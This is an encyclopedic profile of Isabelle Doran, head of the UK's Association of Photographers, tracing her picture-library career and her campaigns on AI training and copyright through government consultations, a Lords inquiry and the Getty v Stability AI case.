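# Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers

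## Her career in photography and the bodies she has served

Isabelle Doran is chief executive of the Association of Photographers (AOP), a UK trade body for professional photographers. Since taking the post in late 2021, she has become one of the main advocates for British photographers in the dispute over generative AI, software trained on existing images, text or sound to produce new material. Many of the best-known image generators were trained on pictures that their developers copied from the web without asking or paying the people who made them. AOP members sell photographs to advertisers, designers and publishers, who can now generate pictures instead of commissioning them.

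On 4 November 2025, Doran gave evidence at the first session of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into AI and copyright. The other three witnesses were the heads of UK Music, the Society of Authors and the News Media Association. In the committee's transcript, *AI and copyright* (2025), she introduces herself as chief executive of the AOP, vice-chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance and board director of the British Copyright Council. She came to all three posts through her work in buying and selling pictures.

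### Picture libraries and design firms

The account of her education and early jobs comes from one biography, published with Doran and Skurczynska's *Understanding Photographers' Interests* (2022) on the British Copyright Council's website. Doran sits on the council's board, and speakers usually supply such biographies themselves. The biography has no dates for her degrees or first jobs, but according to it she had spent 25 years in the photo industry by 2022, so she probably started in the late 1990s.

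She took a BA in photography and an MA in museum management. As a graduate she worked for Tony Stone, a picture agency that later became Getty Images. At Magnum Photos, the photographers' cooperative, she commissioned commercial shoots and handled sales of stock (existing pictures that clients pay to use). The buyers were advertising and design agencies working for brands such as Absolut and Sky and charities such as Amnesty International. She also worked in the design sector, for firms including Conran Design Group and Luminous. Design firms buy pictures, so the biography describes her as having been both supplier and client.

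Her longest job was at a book publisher, where she launched an image library of lifestyle, interiors and food pictures and ran it for over 14 years. The biography doesn't name the library, but it was almost certainly Loupe Images. The best evidence is a committee list from the picture libraries' trade body, printed by the trade news site Photo Archive News, which lists her as "Isabelle Doran – Loupe Images". According to the biography, she joined that committee while working at the publisher. *Loupe Images Remains 'Boutique & Unique'*, an undated item on the same site, quotes her as Loupe's picture library manager, and The Publishing Factory's *Stock Index UK* (2010) lists Loupe under cookery, food and interiors. Who owned Loupe is unconfirmed.

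Doran promoted Loupe on the exclusivity of its pictures. The library did not pass them on to other UK agencies, so clients would not find the same picture of an interior in a rival's catalogue. She told Photo Archive News that unique content of high quality "takes a lot of time and investment". Years later she made a similar point to the Lords committee, calling photographers' ability to differentiate themselves crucial to their livelihoods. Machines that can produce pictures "in the style of" a named photographer threaten that ability.

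### How a photographer earns

In the UK, copyright in a photograph arises automatically when the picture is taken, with no need to register it. The photographer is normally the first owner, even of a commissioned picture, unless they are an employee or sign the right away. Copyright lasts for the photographer's lifetime plus 70 years. Photographers usually sell a licence, which is permission to use the picture on stated terms.

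Loupe's *FAQs* explain that the fee for a "rights-managed" licence depends on the print run, the size and placement of the picture, how long the client will use it and in which countries. A small picture inside a British cookery book therefore costs less than the same picture on a poster across Europe, and a client who wants it for a second purpose pays again. Under a "royalty-free" licence the client pays once and may use the picture many times. Doran compared the two licences in *Rights and Interests of Photographers* (2022), slides for a copyright course that she presented with Anna Skurczynska, legal counsel to the picture libraries' trade body. Photographers and agencies prefer rights-managed licences because these give them the most control. Many clients prefer royalty-free ones, which can lower the market value of images in the long term.

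Most professionals also take commissions, where a client pays for a shoot to a brief and the contract sets how the client may use the results. AOP members often earn this way, mainly from advertising, design and editorial work. The photographer's fee can be a small part of the budget. Doran quoted one member to the Communications and Digital Committee who had lost £100,000 of work. About £20,000 of that was for photography, and the rest would have paid for studio equipment, post-production, a producer and a stylist.

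She told the committee that an average shoot costs between £29,000 and £100,000. Photography at this level is expensive to produce, but a typical member cannot be spending £29,000 afresh on each job. That figure closely matches a total in the 2022 slides, £29,237 "per shoot", which includes £20,475 of investment in standard kit that a photographer uses on many jobs. The other £8,762 covers research, production and finishing. She also said that the members the AOP had surveyed had an average turnover of about £105,000 a year before costs, which would pay for fewer than four shoots at £29,000 each.

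Photographers' past work also matters, because they can earn money from a picture for as long as its copyright lasts. Doran reported that, according to an AOP survey, the average member has about 11,000 images on a website and available to license, and an archive of around 440,000.

Her work on both sides of these deals shapes what she says about AI. She has spent decades in a market where companies routinely pay for permission and the price depends on the use, so she sees an AI developer as one more client who ought to ask first. She also knows how photographers lose control of their pictures. She told the committee that commissioned photographers have "very little control once they have handed it over", because the client publishes the picture and copies spread from there. However, her experience is mostly as a licensor and buyer. Two of her own photographs illustrate the 2022 slides, but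 the biography doesn't mention her ever making a living as a photographer.

### BAPLA and the founding of PICSEL

Doran first held office in a trade body while she was running the publisher's library. In 2012 she joined the board of the British Association of Picture Libraries and Agencies (BAPLA) as a volunteer non-executive director, and from 2014 she chaired it for five years. BAPLA represents businesses that license images. In 2015 most of its members were sole traders and small firms, with some cultural heritage organisations and a handful of larger companies. The committee on which she represented Loupe included people from Getty Images, Corbis and the Nature Picture Library.

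The main institution to come out of her time as chair was a collective management organisation, which licenses many creators' works together and shares out the fees. Such organisations handle uses that are too small and numerous to negotiate individually. For example, a college that photocopies magazine pages cannot contact every photographer whose work appears on them, so it buys a single "blanket" licence. The collecting bodies then pass the money on to people who can show that they had pictures in print. The trade calls this secondary licensing because it follows the primary licence under which the magazine first ran the picture.

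In November 2015 Doran issued a statement, published in full by Photo Archive News, explaining why BAPLA's members had voted to set up their own collecting body. Some members had claimed secondary royalties since 2002, often on behalf of the photographers they represented. The paperwork had steadily increased, and unspecified changes in 2014 and 2015 had left them unsure which claims they could still make. An EU directive, due to take effect in April 2016, would let rights holders choose their collecting body and require every such body to treat all categories of rights holder equally, report openly and distribute royalties fairly. BAPLA's members saw the directive as a chance to set up a competitor. The new body would be a not-for-profit company with an independent board, and claimants could use it without committing to it exclusively.

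The result was PICSEL, which BAPLA established in 2016, according to PICSEL's own profile. PICSEL and DACS, a collecting society for visual artists that dates from 1984, both became members of the Copyright Licensing Agency in March of what appears to be 2017, according to *PICSEL becomes member of Copyright Licensing Agency* by CEPIC, the European association of picture agencies. The Copyright Licensing Agency sells copying licences to schools, businesses and public bodies. Doran chaired PICSEL at some point before 2022, but the biography doesn't give the dates.

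The 2015 statement came from an interested party. Agencies and photographers both have a claim on secondary royalties, and a body open to picture libraries would strengthen the agencies' position. Doran evidently expected this concern, because her covering note assured readers that BAPLA's members had "image makers, such as photographers, interests at heart". The episode also gave her working knowledge of a system that pays creators year after year for mass copying, and she now wants AI companies to follow that model.

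### The AOP and the wider alliances

On 4 October 2021 the Association of Photographers (AOP) announced Doran as its next chief executive, starting on 1 November. She moved from representing BAPLA's members, mostly businesses that sell other people's pictures, to representing the AOP's, who are mostly freelance photographers.

The AOP began in 1968 as the Association of Fashion and Advertising Photographers. Its founders wanted to resist what they saw as unreasonable demands from model agencies, according to Wikipedia's article *Association of Photographers*. Today it campaigns on photographers' rights, runs annual awards and offers photographers free terms and conditions for commissioned work, according to its *About us* page. Doran told the Lords committee that it has about 3,000 photographer members and also represents photographers' agents, university courses and students. She put the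 number of professional photographers in England and Wales at roughly 50,000, a figure she called unofficial. On those numbers, the AOP directly represents about 6 per cent of the profession. Its membership is weighted towards advertising and design and includes few of the wedding and portrait photographers who sell to the public.

Her other posts give her a wider hearing than an association of that size could command alone:

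- The British Copyright Council, founded in 1965, is a forum for organisations that represent creators, performers, publishers and collecting societies. Government departments consult it, and it has observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for copyright and patents. Doran is its director for artistic works, a seat that the members in that field nominate. Gwen Thomas, the AOP's business and legal director, held it in 2013, as the British Copyright Council reported at the time. Doran had already served on the council's education working group as BAPLA's representative.
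- The Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA) brings together unions and associations of individual creators, among them the National Union of Journalists, Equity and the Society of Authors. In the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Written evidence (LLM0039)*, for an earlier Lords inquiry, it counted 19 member organisations with more than 400,000 creators between them. By November 2025 its chair, Anna Ganley, was putting the total at half a million. Someone who belongs to two of the organisations may count twice.
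- The Alliance for IP is a coalition of trade bodies that lobbies for stronger protection of intellectual property. Doran was a representative on its board before 2022, again without published dates.

She appears to have kept these posts through the first half of 2026. In a February talk, which a newsletter for freelance journalists printed as *This is for the future of humanity*, she described herself as co-vice-chair of the CRA, alongside Deborah Annetts of the Incorporated Society of Musicians. In May the British Copyright Council's *Who we are* still listed her as a director and as chief executive of the AOP.

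### How an image model learns from photographs

Doran told the same audience that she had needed to learn the technology quickly, because critics who did not understand it would be told they were "living in the past". The process she had to learn starts with scraping, in which a program goes through millions of web pages and copies the images it finds, or records their addresses, along with any text that describes them.

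Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise, like the static on an untuned television, to one of the scraped pictures. The model receives the noisy picture and its description and estimates the noise that was added. The software compares this estimate with the actual noise, then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the next estimate slightly better. Over a huge number of rounds, with noise ranging from faint to complete static, the model learns what pictures that fit a given description tend to look like. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt.

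Doran gave a fair summary of the process in The Freelance, saying that developers add noise to an image and then reverse it, and that this is "pattern recognition for machines". She added that "memorisation definitely exists in these machines", which is true of some pictures. A finished model contains weights rather than photographs, but it can closely reproduce certain training images, especially those that appeared many times in the collection. Most pictures have only a slight effect, spread across weights that every other picture also helped to set, and a developer has no simple way to remove one photographer's work short of retraining the model without it. That is why she insisted to the Lords committee that consent "must come first".

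## How copyright, and then AI, became her main cause

Doran campaigned against unpaid use of photographs long before image generators existed. While she ran Loupe Images and chaired BAPLA, her opponents were search engines and social media platforms. Many of her arguments against AI companies come from that earlier dispute.

### Google Images and the "value block"

CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, had lobbied Google for several years over how Google Images displayed its members' pictures. Google replied that finding a photographer's work was easier than ever, particularly with reverse image search, in which the user submits a picture instead of words. In *Google Images put to the test*, an undated article for BAPLA's website, Doran described checking this claim from the perspective of a buyer who wants to license a picture legally.

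Doran searched for keywords that Loupe used on its own site, then followed the links that Google attached to one of Loupe's pictures. Some led to publishers with permission to use it, and others to social media pages and to businesses using it without paying. Google returned both the picture and the library only when she added Loupe's name to the search, which a buyer who had never heard of Loupe could not have done. This was a test by one small library on its own behalf, and Doran mentions only keyword searches, so she didn't directly check Google's claim about reverse image search. But a buyer still looking for a picture has nothing to submit to a reverse search.

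Doran (2018), in *Protecting image copyright online*, her slides for a conference of CEPIC and the media standards body IPTC on 31 May, called the wider problem a "value block". It builds up in four steps:

1. Someone joins a platform such as Pinterest and accepts its terms of service, which let the platform pass on whatever its users upload.
2. That person uploads a photograph belonging to somebody else. The platform doesn't check who owns it, because a rule known as the hosting defence generally protects platforms from liability for users' uploads until they learn of an infringement.
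3. The platform encourages other users to share the picture and supplies it to outside companies. A commercial blog can then "frame" it, displaying the picture on its own page while the file stays on the platform.
4. The platform earns advertising money from the visitors. The photographer and the library earn nothing and have lost control of where the picture appears.

In one of Doran's examples, a commercial blog put a picture on Pinterest and then licensed it to an American property newsfeed without permission. Neither the blog nor an ordinary user can legally license a picture they don't own, so the photographer still has a claim at every step, but pursuing it is difficult. She said that the small claims court for intellectual property took a lot of time and money for low awards, and that platforms' own complaint systems suited people reporting either one infringement or millions.

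Her figures show that infringement was common, but not what it cost. In a 2015 survey, 94 per cent of BAPLA members had come across infringement of their pictures online. A tracking service also logged infringements for Loupe over three months, under the heading of 4,792 images. Across the seven platforms covered, 92 per cent of the infringements were on Pinterest, followed by Tumblr at 3 per cent, with Facebook at zero. Loupe specialised in interiors and food, which people like to collect on Pinterest, so a news or sports library might have had very different results.

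She finished by asking for more research into technology for protecting pictures, at no cost to libraries and creators; enforcement rules that supported commercial licensing; and a responsibility on platforms to enable fair payment. She also warned governments never to use copyright as a "bargaining chip", for example by accepting technology companies' investment in return for American-style fair use, a flexible defence for some unlicensed copying.

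Her case against AI companies repeats much of this. She still wants the company that profits from pictures to pay for them, objects to making photographers do the work of enforcement, and opposes weakening copyright to attract investment. Her main new demand is transparency. In 2018, tracking software could find many unauthorised copies because they were on public web pages. Photographers usually can't see copies in a developer's private training collection, so they rely on the developer to disclose them.

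### The 2022 exception

Doran had led the AOP for less than eight months when, on 28 June 2022, the government announced plans for a much larger change to copyright. Since 2014, UK law had let people copy works without permission for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. Wolters Kluwer's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* reported that the government planned to allow it for all purposes. Copyright owners would not have been able to opt out, and Bird & Bird's *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining* described the plan as the most permissive option officials had considered.

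Opposition came from well beyond photography. On 20 July, the Premier League, the News Media Association and groups representing photographers, music publishers, filmmakers and magazines wrote to the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, according to Wiggin's *News Media reports on dissatisfaction of content creators*. The AOP also wrote to the Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible for copyright, as did Getty Images and DACS, according to CEPIC's *Responsible AI is sustainable AI*.

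In August 2022, Doran and Nick Dunmur, the AOP's head of business and legal, told members that they needed to show the economic harm the exception could do, and promised a survey (Doran and Dunmur, 2022). Collecting evidence of members' losses and presenting it to ministers has been central to Doran's campaigning since.

The AOP objected that under the exception photographers would lose the fees that AI developers would otherwise have to pay, and would then have to compete with the systems trained on their pictures. Baker quoted these objections at length in *UK proposes new data law that could have serious copyright implications*. In October Dunmur, writing for the AOP, explained to members that generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney needed pictures with captions and keywords, which is what photographers put online. He advised them to ban scraping in their websites' terms of use, which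 would give them evidence of any later breach. He doubted that any developer would negotiate over a few hundred photographs, but thought photographers could be paid through a collecting body such as DACS or PICSEL.

Ministers dropped the plan in early 2023. In a 2025 article for the *British Journal of Photography*, *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, Doran credited the "combined efforts" of parliamentarians and creative organisations, including the AOP. Her description is fair. The AOP helped explain the plan to photographers, but the newspapers and the Premier League had far more influence over ministers.

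### The first image generators

In April 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards and refused it because he had made the picture with AI. Doran responded that people might no longer be able to trust what they saw online. According to Digital Camera World's *Association of Photographers comments on AI, after World Photo Awards controversy* (2023), she wanted AI-generated images to be labelled and distinguished generators from tools that assist with editing. Many AOP members use such tools, so the distinction let her oppose generators without asking photographers to give up their software.

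She made the argument about payment in the same month. Newsio's *AI art generators face backlash from artists* (2023), a copy of a Sky News report, quotes her as saying that developers had built their collections by scraping without permission and that photographers "must be remunerated". Tim Flach, an animal photographer and then the AOP's president, showed Sky News how he could use AI to generate a picture much like his own photograph of a tiger. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, replied that its models helped artists as digital cameras had, and would "grow the pie for paid artistic work". Its published reply did not address payment for the training pictures.

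The government was then planning a voluntary code of practice on copyright and AI, which it hoped to have ready by that summer. AI companies and copyright owners never agreed on one, and ministers went back to changing the law.

### The consultation of 2024–25

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a ten-week consultation on copyright and AI. As the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later summarised them, the options were:

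- **Option 0:** leave the law as it was.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception for data mining, including commercial AI training.
- **Option 3:** create a similar exception, but let owners opt out and require developers to be more open about what they use.

Ministers preferred option 3. Chris Bryant, the minister who presented it, told Parliament that if Britain required explicit permission, foreign developers might still train on British works overseas while British AI companies fell behind.

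On 16 December, the day before the consultation opened, the AOP and 41 other organisations launched the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. According to the AOP, they asked the government to protect copyright so that a market in licences could grow, to secure "meaningful transparency" about training, and to treat both as good for economic growth. The coalition included organisations much bigger than the AOP, such as Getty Images and the Motion Picture Association. In its first response, quoted in PetaPixel's *UK Photographers Reject Government Plan to Allow AI Companies to Train*, the coalition welcomed transparency but refused to accept it as a "trade off" for weaker copyright. Doran had relied on the same principle in her 2018 warning about bargaining chips.

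Alongside the coalition's work, the AOP held a "town hall" for members in January, advised them on how to respond, drafted letters for them to send to their MPs and submitted its own 29-page reply. Doran wrote that option 1, if accompanied by transparency, was the closest to photographers' normal business practice, and she called the opt-out unworkable.

The government received 11,520 responses, of which 81 per cent supported option 1, 10 per cent option 0 and only 3 per cent option 3. Most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and many people had copied or adapted templates circulated by campaigners. The percentages therefore reflect how well those industries mobilised rather than what the public thought. Option 3 also had little support on the other side of the debate. Several AI developers told the government that so many owners might opt out that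 the exception would have little practical effect.

### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

While the consultation was open, campaigners saw a chance to add a transparency duty to a data bill going through Parliament. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led the attempt with amendments that would have made AI developers disclose the copyright works they used. By Doran's count, the Lords tried five times and the government refused each time.

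Doran lobbied MPs and ministers, mostly through the Creators' Rights Alliance. She and her colleagues organised drop-in sessions for Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs, and one Liberal Democrat, Victoria Collins, used statistics in Parliament that came from the alliance and its members. National newspapers ran their own campaign, printing the slogan "Make it fair" across their front pages for a day. Doran told The Freelance that ministers and civil servants had been surprised to see creators and news publishers working together.

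Kidron lost the vote on disclosure, but the government made two concessions to get the bill passed. Section 135 of the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, covering access to data, transparency, technical measures, licensing and enforcement. Both were due by 18 March 2026, which gave organisations like the AOP a deadline for submitting their own evidence. Neither section gave photographers a new right to find out whether a developer had used their pictures.

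### The Lords inquiry and "Brave New World?"

In October 2025 the Association of Photographers (AOP) joined DACS, PICSEL and other visual arts bodies in calling for AI companies to pay for past use of their members' work, as The Art Newspaper (2025) reported. In a joint statement, the AOP, the Association of Illustrators and others pointed out that AI companies had signed deals with publishers and social media firms, but far fewer with the visual sector. A licensing market can therefore grow quickly without paying Doran's members much.

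Doran presented the photographers' case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 4 November. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) lists 16 questions for that session. The committee heard 21 witnesses over seven sessions in total, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026).

Meanwhile, consultants had begun the government's impact assessment. Doran feared that officials would concentrate on AI's opportunities and overlook what was happening to individual creators. Five members of the CRA therefore combined their surveys in a report, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Generative AI*, and launched it near King's Cross in London on 29 January 2026. *Brave New World?* (2026), the Association of Photographers' press release for the launch, lists the publishers as the AOP, the Independent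 Society of Musicians, the Society of Authors, Equity and the Association of Illustrators. Together they represented over 80,000 creators. Doran promoted the report and her association contributed data, but she credited a researcher at the musicians' society with producing it.

The five organisations set out their demands as the CLEAR framework, which the law firm Wiggin summarised:

- **Consent and licensing:** creators decide whether developers may train on their work, and receive payment if they agree.
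- **Licensing by sector:** each creative field develops its own arrangements with its unions and trade bodies, with minimum standards in law if necessary.
- **Ethical use:** developers build their training collections only from lawfully licensed works.
- **Accountability and transparency:** developers disclose their training data, give creators a simple way to check for their work, and explain whether outputs rely on an identifiable style, voice or performer.
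- **Remuneration:** creators share in the money that AI makes.

The licensing section also warned that powerful intermediaries could negotiate secret deals and keep most of the revenue. Picture libraries like the one Doran ran are intermediaries. A library can sign an AI deal that suits the library but pays its photographers very little.

According to the report, 99 per cent of about 10,000 creators surveyed said that developers had scraped their work without consent. Many of them are probably right, since the largest training collections contain billions of items from the web. However, the figure mainly measures what creators believe, because most cannot check whether their work was taken, which is the reason for demanding transparency.

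### What the government did in 2026

On 6 March, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its conclusions in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). It wanted the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out, make transparency compulsory, support a fair licensing market and encourage AI models developed in the UK. It also recommended protection against digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice) and against harmful outputs "in the style of" a creator. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee thought the problem was that developers used works without licences and disclosed too little for owners to enforce their rights, not that copyright law was out of date.

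These conclusions are close to Doran's position, especially on transparency and style. Her evidence was one influence among many, since other witnesses and organisations had pressed for much the same things.

On 18 March the government published the report and impact assessment that the Act required. It said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, citing strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and developments abroad. It quoted the CRA, which had told the consultation that opting out would be "significantly burdensome" for individual creators and impossible for large volumes of work. This was a central concern for photographers with hundreds of thousands of archived pictures.

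This was the campaign's biggest success since 2022, but it was a defensive one. The UK Government did not rule out introducing an exception later. It declined to intervene in the licensing market and chose to develop "best practice" on transparency with industry before deciding whether to legislate. It also left the law on models trained abroad unchanged, partly because some developers might withdraw their products from Britain if they needed licences for training done elsewhere. Most of the best-known models come from abroad, so this limits what photographers can gain from stronger rules on training in the UK.

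The government's reply, which the Lords Communications and Digital Committee published on 15 May, kept to this approach. Ministers confirmed that they had no preferred option. They promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, an interim report on AI labelling in the autumn, a review of how creators can control their work online, and a working group for smaller creative organisations. According to Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the retreat from the opt-out but insisted that only compulsory transparency would work. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that the government worried disclosure rules could burden smaller companies or push training overseas.

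Progress was slow after that. Phelan's public petition for a legal duty of disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, passed the 10,000 signatures that require a government response. On 27 August ministers replied that they were still considering what role such a duty might play. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee for culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which department was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the consultation on digital replicas would begin, since the summer had passed without it.

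The courts may settle part of the question first. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the UK, and in 2025 the High Court ruled that importing Stable Diffusion did not infringe copyright, because it found no evidence that the model contained copies of Getty's pictures. Getty appealed, and in 2026 Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. The government is waiting for the result before it reconsiders the law on models trained abroad.

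## What she asks for and what her opponents answer

Doran campaigns against image generators trained on photographs without permission, not against AI in general. She accepts AI editing tools, and in the talk printed by The Freelance she distinguished generators from AI that examines X-rays. She also hopes to work with new British developers who want high-quality pictures, as long as photographers consent and are paid every year.

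Her main opponents are the technology industry's trade bodies. Three of them gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025: the Startup Coalition, techUK, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many of the largest AI developers.

### Consent before use

Copyright in a photograph is automatic, so Doran objects to any system that makes photographers reserve rights they already hold. In her *British Journal of Photography* article, she compares a photographer's website to a house whose owner leaves the front door open so an estate agent can come in and record it. Burglars use the same door to steal the furniture and sell it. Under an opt-out, the owner has to leave a note on the door or the furniture telling them not to. Shutting the door keeps the burglars out, but then clients searching online can't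 find the photographer.

The comparison with burglary works better as a complaint about who has to do the work than as a description of scraping, which leaves the photographer's files where they were. Photographers can only put notices on their own websites, but copies of their pictures also appear on the websites of clients, publishers and social media platforms. Labelling all 440,000 pictures in an average archive would be a huge job.

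The industry answers that asking permission first is impossible at this scale. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA told the committee that developers train on billions of web pages, perhaps trillions, and that the value of any single item is "in effect, zero". Antony Walker of techUK defended the opt-out as a way to create a market, because an exception would bring training to Britain and owners who reserved their rights could then negotiate. Sinclair added that opting out already works in practice. By 2023, 48 per cent of news publishers were blocking OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects its web pages, and Apple and Google offered finer controls.

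A photographer can therefore often block a training crawler and stay in search results, so Doran's comparison to a single front door is out of date. But Owen Meredith of the News Media Association told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that publishers could not keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without also removing it from Google's search results. Other witnesses complained that some crawlers ignored instructions not to crawl.

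There is also evidence that people don't use opt-outs even when they can. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who used to work at Stability AI and now runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that when he ran such a scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10 per cent of the people offered an opt-out used it. He thought that many had missed the email or not understood it. This is one company's experience, reported by an opponent of opt-outs. But an official, Oliver Ilott, told the same committee that if opting out became very easy, everyone might do it, and the exception would no longer give developers material to train on. An opt-out is useful to developers partly because many owners won't get round to using it, which is a good reason to prefer Doran's rule.

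### Is the training illegal?

Doran has written that scraping photographs without permission or payment is clearly illegal in the UK. She has also called it theft, which is legally wrong because theft in England requires an intention to deprive the owner of something permanently, and a photographer whose picture has been copied still has it.

Her case on copyright is much stronger. Developers copy pictures to build a training collection. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that developers need a licence where no exception applies. The UK's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. Even Sinclair accepted that developers make copies during training. He called the copying "non-expressive", because developers generally don't share the copies with the public, and said this was why countries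 had introduced exceptions. Doran is therefore probably right about commercial training carried out in the UK, but no British court has confirmed it.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* did not settle the question, though it had seemed likely to. Getty accused Stability of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped the central claim because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge later had the court's order state that she had not decided that claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

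That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies made elsewhere, such as pirated DVDs. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in Britain, so bringing the model into the country was also unlawful (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could count as an imported article. But it decided that the file was not an infringing copy because it did not contain Getty's pictures. The expert report quoted in Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* also supports the view that the pictures were not in the file.

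Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" doesn't need to contain an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agreed, photographers could have a claim in Britain over models trained abroad. Pinsent Masons has pointed out that the appeal won't answer every UK question about AI and copyright. It can't settle whether training AI models in the UK is lawful, because Getty withdrew that claim.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that, unless Getty wins, developers can avoid UK copyright law by training elsewhere. Doran told the Lords that technology companies seemed to flout UK law "by training overseas", but training overseas lets them avoid the law without breaking it. Meredith proposed closing this gap by requiring any developer that operates in the UK to negotiate with rights holders, wherever the training took place. This would help photographers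 more than a consent rule that applied only to training in Britain, but some developers might withdraw their products.

### Learning from pictures

The industry also argues that training shouldn't need permission. Sinclair told the committee that people learn from what they read, then sell work based on it, without owing the authors anything. He thinks AI models do the same, and that copyright should apply only when an output is too close to somebody's work. Lord Knight, a member of the committee, had put a similar argument to Doran's panel in November, after hearing it from a technology investor in Silicon Valley.

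Doran usually replies that generators are pattern-predicting machines that produce "derivatives" of their training pictures. This describes the software, but it doesn't explain why a machine should need a licence to learn when a person doesn't. Lord Knight's better reply was that somebody has usually paid for the books, newspapers and television that people learn from. This argument helps authors more than photographers, whose websites are free to look at.

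Two other differences matter more for photographers. A developer has to add a copy of a photograph to a collection, which a person can study the photograph without doing. A generator can also serve any number of clients at once, while a photographer who imitates another can take only so many jobs. These are good reasons for the law to treat people and machines differently, even if the two learn in similar ways.

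The trade bodies argue that stricter rules would drive investment away. Sinclair cited a study commissioned by the CCIA that estimated a data mining exception was worth £1 billion to £2 billion a year in UK investment, or 20 to 40 per cent of the AI investment otherwise expected. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition pointed out that university researchers can train under the non-commercial exception but can't turn the results into a business. That is a real drawback of the current law. But the CCIA's figure is an interested party's estimate of investment gained, and Sinclair did not weigh it against any losses to photographers.

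### Transparency

Doran wants developers to disclose which works they used, how and where they got them, and how those works shaped the model. She told the committee that this need not reveal trade secrets, and compared it to food labelling, which shows shoppers the ingredients but not exactly how the manufacturer made the product.

Doran needs more detail than a food label gives, because photographers need to be able to look up individual pictures in the training data. A label on a loaf lists wheat, but it doesn't show a farmer whether the wheat came from his field. The EU's disclosure rules are closer to the label, because they require only a summary of the data.

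The trade bodies object most strongly to this level of detail. Sinclair said listing every source would be the largest regulatory disclosure in history, and would help attackers "poison" models by planting harmful material in the pages used to train them. Ali said start-ups could not afford to store and search such records, and had no register of copyright works to check them against. Walker warned that if developers had to reveal valuable information about their models in Britain but not in America, their lawyers would tell them to train in America.

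Newton-Rex gave the committee the best reply on cost. Developers already keep records of where they found their data, because they will want to train another model later. They could publish the collections they started from, the rules they used to filter them, and the web addresses and dates of their downloads. Anyone with the skills could then reconstruct the training data. He also doubted that the data was a trade secret, since many companies train on the same material. When Stability AI wanted to know which music collections it could license, a consultant listed them in half a day.

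Creators' representatives disagree about who should see the records. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' collecting society, suggested that developers could disclose them in confidence to organisations negotiating a licence. This would ease much of the concern about secrets. Newton-Rex wanted them made public because most individuals couldn't otherwise check for their own work. Doran's members would need either public records or a collecting society to search on their behalf.

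The third part of her request is much harder to meet. A developer can list the pictures it used but can't easily tell how much each one contributed. Researchers can estimate the influence of individual pictures, but for a collection of billions the estimates are unreliable and take a lot of computing power.

Disclosure also comes too late to prevent the use. Doran said that when one large image collection became searchable, some members found their pictures in it but didn't know what to do next. Transparency helps them only if they also have a practical way to get paid.

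### Payment for past and future use

Doran wants developers to pay for what they have already used before photographers discuss new licences. The Association of Photographers (AOP), the Association of Illustrators (AOI), DACS and PICSEL set out this demand in *A statement from leading organisations representing Visual Artists, Photographers, Illustrators*, calling for "retrospective settlement mechanisms" for models trained on unlicensed works. They were more careful about the law than Doran, saying that many past uses had "likely" infringed rights in several countries. As an incentive for developers, they suggested that a fair settlement might make creators more willing to open up the many professional pictures held behind paywalls, in private archives or offline.

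She wants payment to continue every year. In her talk to freelance journalists, she dismissed one-off fees of £30 or £300 and said that developers should pay "almost a living wage type of amount", because their programs displace creators' jobs. She also bases her demand on models being unable to unlearn. She says AI companies themselves insist on this and compare it to unlearning the alphabet.

The claim is roughly right for a finished model, since only retraining without a picture is sure to remove its influence. Researchers have developed methods that need less computing and can, for example, stop a model from imitating a named artist. But these often hide what the model learned instead of erasing it, and other researchers have recovered supposedly erased material. However, developers regularly replace their models and can leave a photographer's work out of the next one. The difficulty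 of unlearning therefore supports payment for as long as a company uses the model, but not forever.

Annual payment seems realistic. Doran said she hadn't yet seen an AI deal that worked this way, but Newton-Rex described one from his time at Stability AI, which licensed 800,000 songs for a share of revenue.

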